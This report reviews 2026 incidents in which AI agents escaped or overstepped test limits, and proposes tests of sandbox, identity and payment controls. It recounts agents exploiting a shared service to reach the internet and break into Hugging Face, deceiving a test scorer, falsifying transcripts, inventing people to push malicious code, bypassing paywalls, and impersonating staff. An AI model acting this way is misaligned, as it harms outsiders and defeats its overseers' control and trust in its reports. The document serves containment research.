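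Collections of real cases help testers decide which situations to try. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and hid that it had done so. The list can't be used to calculate how often such cases occur, because it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

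The most serious known failure of an agent limit began in July 2026, during tests of AI agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran its agents in sandboxes without internet access and kept most agents from communicating with each other. The sandboxes could reach one shared internal service, which supplied software and had its own internet connection. The agents exploited flaws in this service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

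They then ran their own code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Others gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had joined an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could deceive it.

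A limit that holds against one agent can fail when many agents test it. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, there would be a 70% chance that at least one would succeed. If the agents shared a message board, the successful agent could post its method for the others to use.

The incident also shows how much a model's tendencies depend on the setup. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same test, and found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. An operator who replaces the harness may lose this protection even though the weights are the same.

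OpenAI missed two chances to stop the agents. One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know what it meant. They closed one route and rebuilt the software service, which also erased the message board. The agents had a new board and new internet access by 8 July. After the repair, OpenAI should have tested whether agents could still communicate or get online by any method, and confirmed that the old flaw was gone.

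OpenAI had a program that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the program would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and gives it tools. It is also isolating sandboxes more strictly. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In training, OpenAI rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

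METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a good reason to keep logs where an agent can't write to them.

### Tests with access to the internet

AISI had its own incident in the same month, which its *Incident Report* describes. The agents in a hacking exercise on a simulated network didn't have to escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. It had also turned off the developers' safety filters. The testers expected the agents to attack only the simulation, but no technical control restricted them to it.

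In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The false identities also show that an ordinary sign-up form does little to restrict an agent.

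Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that 9 of the 10 runs involved its model Mythos 5. That is 21% of the 43 runs with that model, compared with 1 of 35 runs (3%) with GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure is a rate for normal use, because AISI ran a single difficult challenge and a mistake in some of the prompts led agents to believe that there was no permitted solution.

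AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring, and testers have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default. It also checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests that an outside partner built for the company, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left it connected, and in four incidents Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Trying to open an outside web page before each test would have revealed the mistake.

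Anthropic has since built an automatic monitor that looks for agents trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes and found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside systems.

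### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

Less dramatic failures may be more relevant to most operators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form it should have left alone, and getting around limits in its web-reading tool. In other cases, Claude reached data that websites had reserved for people who had an access token or had paid a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

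Anthropic considers the effects minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. Willison (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had also submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none.

The cases involving tokens and fees are directly relevant to limits on payments and credentials. A spending cap can't stop an agent from getting goods without paying, so a test that only checks whether the agent exceeds its budget would show the cap working. Testers should also compare what the agent obtained with what it was allowed to obtain.

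A badly isolated test can harm outsiders. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports three events in October 2026, during an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents looked for weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but they did not access private data. They couldn't have reached the site from a fully isolated test.

### What happens against defenders, and what nobody has noticed

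A laboratory success proves that a model can perform certain steps on the machines it was given, but not that the agent could keep going once a security team, a cloud company or the police started looking for it. The Hugging Face attack comes closest to a test against real defences, since the agents broke into a working company. But they ran on OpenAI's machines, OpenAI paid for the computing, and they stopped when OpenAI ended their runs. They did not have to find hardware, earn money or hide from their host for months.

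A lack of known cases is weak evidence in the other direction. If testers see no breach in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

3 ÷ n

Agents can complete 300 test runs without a breach and still have a breach rate of 1%. At that rate, an operator whose agents do 10,000 tasks a day could see 100 breaches a day. Even the 1% bound holds only if the tests resemble the real work and testers would recognise a breach.

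Breaches of access limits often go unrecognised for months. On 23 September 2026, Cable, Chiu and colleagues reported in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* that agents had been using a public web-security service to get around access limits since at least 6 March. The agents had ordinary research tasks, but on three occasions they tried to break into websites that held the data they were looking for, including an Australian government site. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that these attempts had succeeded, though they had only public records to check. OpenAI has confirmed that a group of agents linked to two of the attempts was its own.

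A search for break-ins can find only those in the records it covers. Anthropic's first review of about 141,000 transcripts found three of its four break-ins. It missed the fourth, from January, because it didn't include that set of transcripts. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely and found no further case of similar severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first review that there were no other cases that serious, but it covers only one company's agents. An operator who runs an open-weight model on a private machine may keep no transcripts to search.

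### Tests that are still missing

The hardware limits still need to be tested against an active defender. RepliBench uses simulated services, and Palisade gave its agents unprotected machines. Testers could build a closed network in which only a few servers have suitable accelerators, release an agent into it and give a security team the tools that a normal company has. They should record the number of running copies each hour to measure the combined effect of copying and removal. They should also repeat the test with a model that needs eight accelerators, since it could run on far fewer machines than a 27-billion-parameter model and results for the smaller model reveal little about it.

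Identity checks most urgently need a new test, because the published result is from 2025 and AISI expected it to become outdated. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* mentions that models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI tried to get past registration and bot checks while working on benchmark tasks. The investigators could not establish that any attempt had worked, and a bot check is much easier to pass than the physical ID and live selfie checks that some companies now require. With a cloud company's consent, testers could try current models on its full sign-up process. They should test agents working alone and agents with a paid human helper, and count the genuine customers that the check rejects.

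Payment limits need a test that lasts for months. RepliBench measured whether models could make cryptocurrency transactions and persuade simulated people to send them money, but neither skill shows that an agent can support itself. Suppose testers give an agent $1,000 and charge it $88 a day for its model. Without income, it will run out of money on the twelfth day. If it is still running after three months, it has earned at least $6,900, as long as the testers exclude gifts and purchases by people who only want to see the experiment succeed. They could also ask a stablecoin issuer to freeze the agent's wallet, and check whether the freeze takes effect before the agent moves its money.

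Each of these tests could miss how the limits work together. An agent might earn enough to rent a server but have no identity to rent it with, or pass the identity check and lose the account a week later. A complete test would make one agent earn its money, open its own account, rent a machine and stay online while the provider tried to find it. AISI named realistic end-to-end tests as a priority in 2025 and warned they would be hard to build. The 2026 incidents add another difficulty, because testers would have to let the agent deal with real businesses and still be certain they could stop it.
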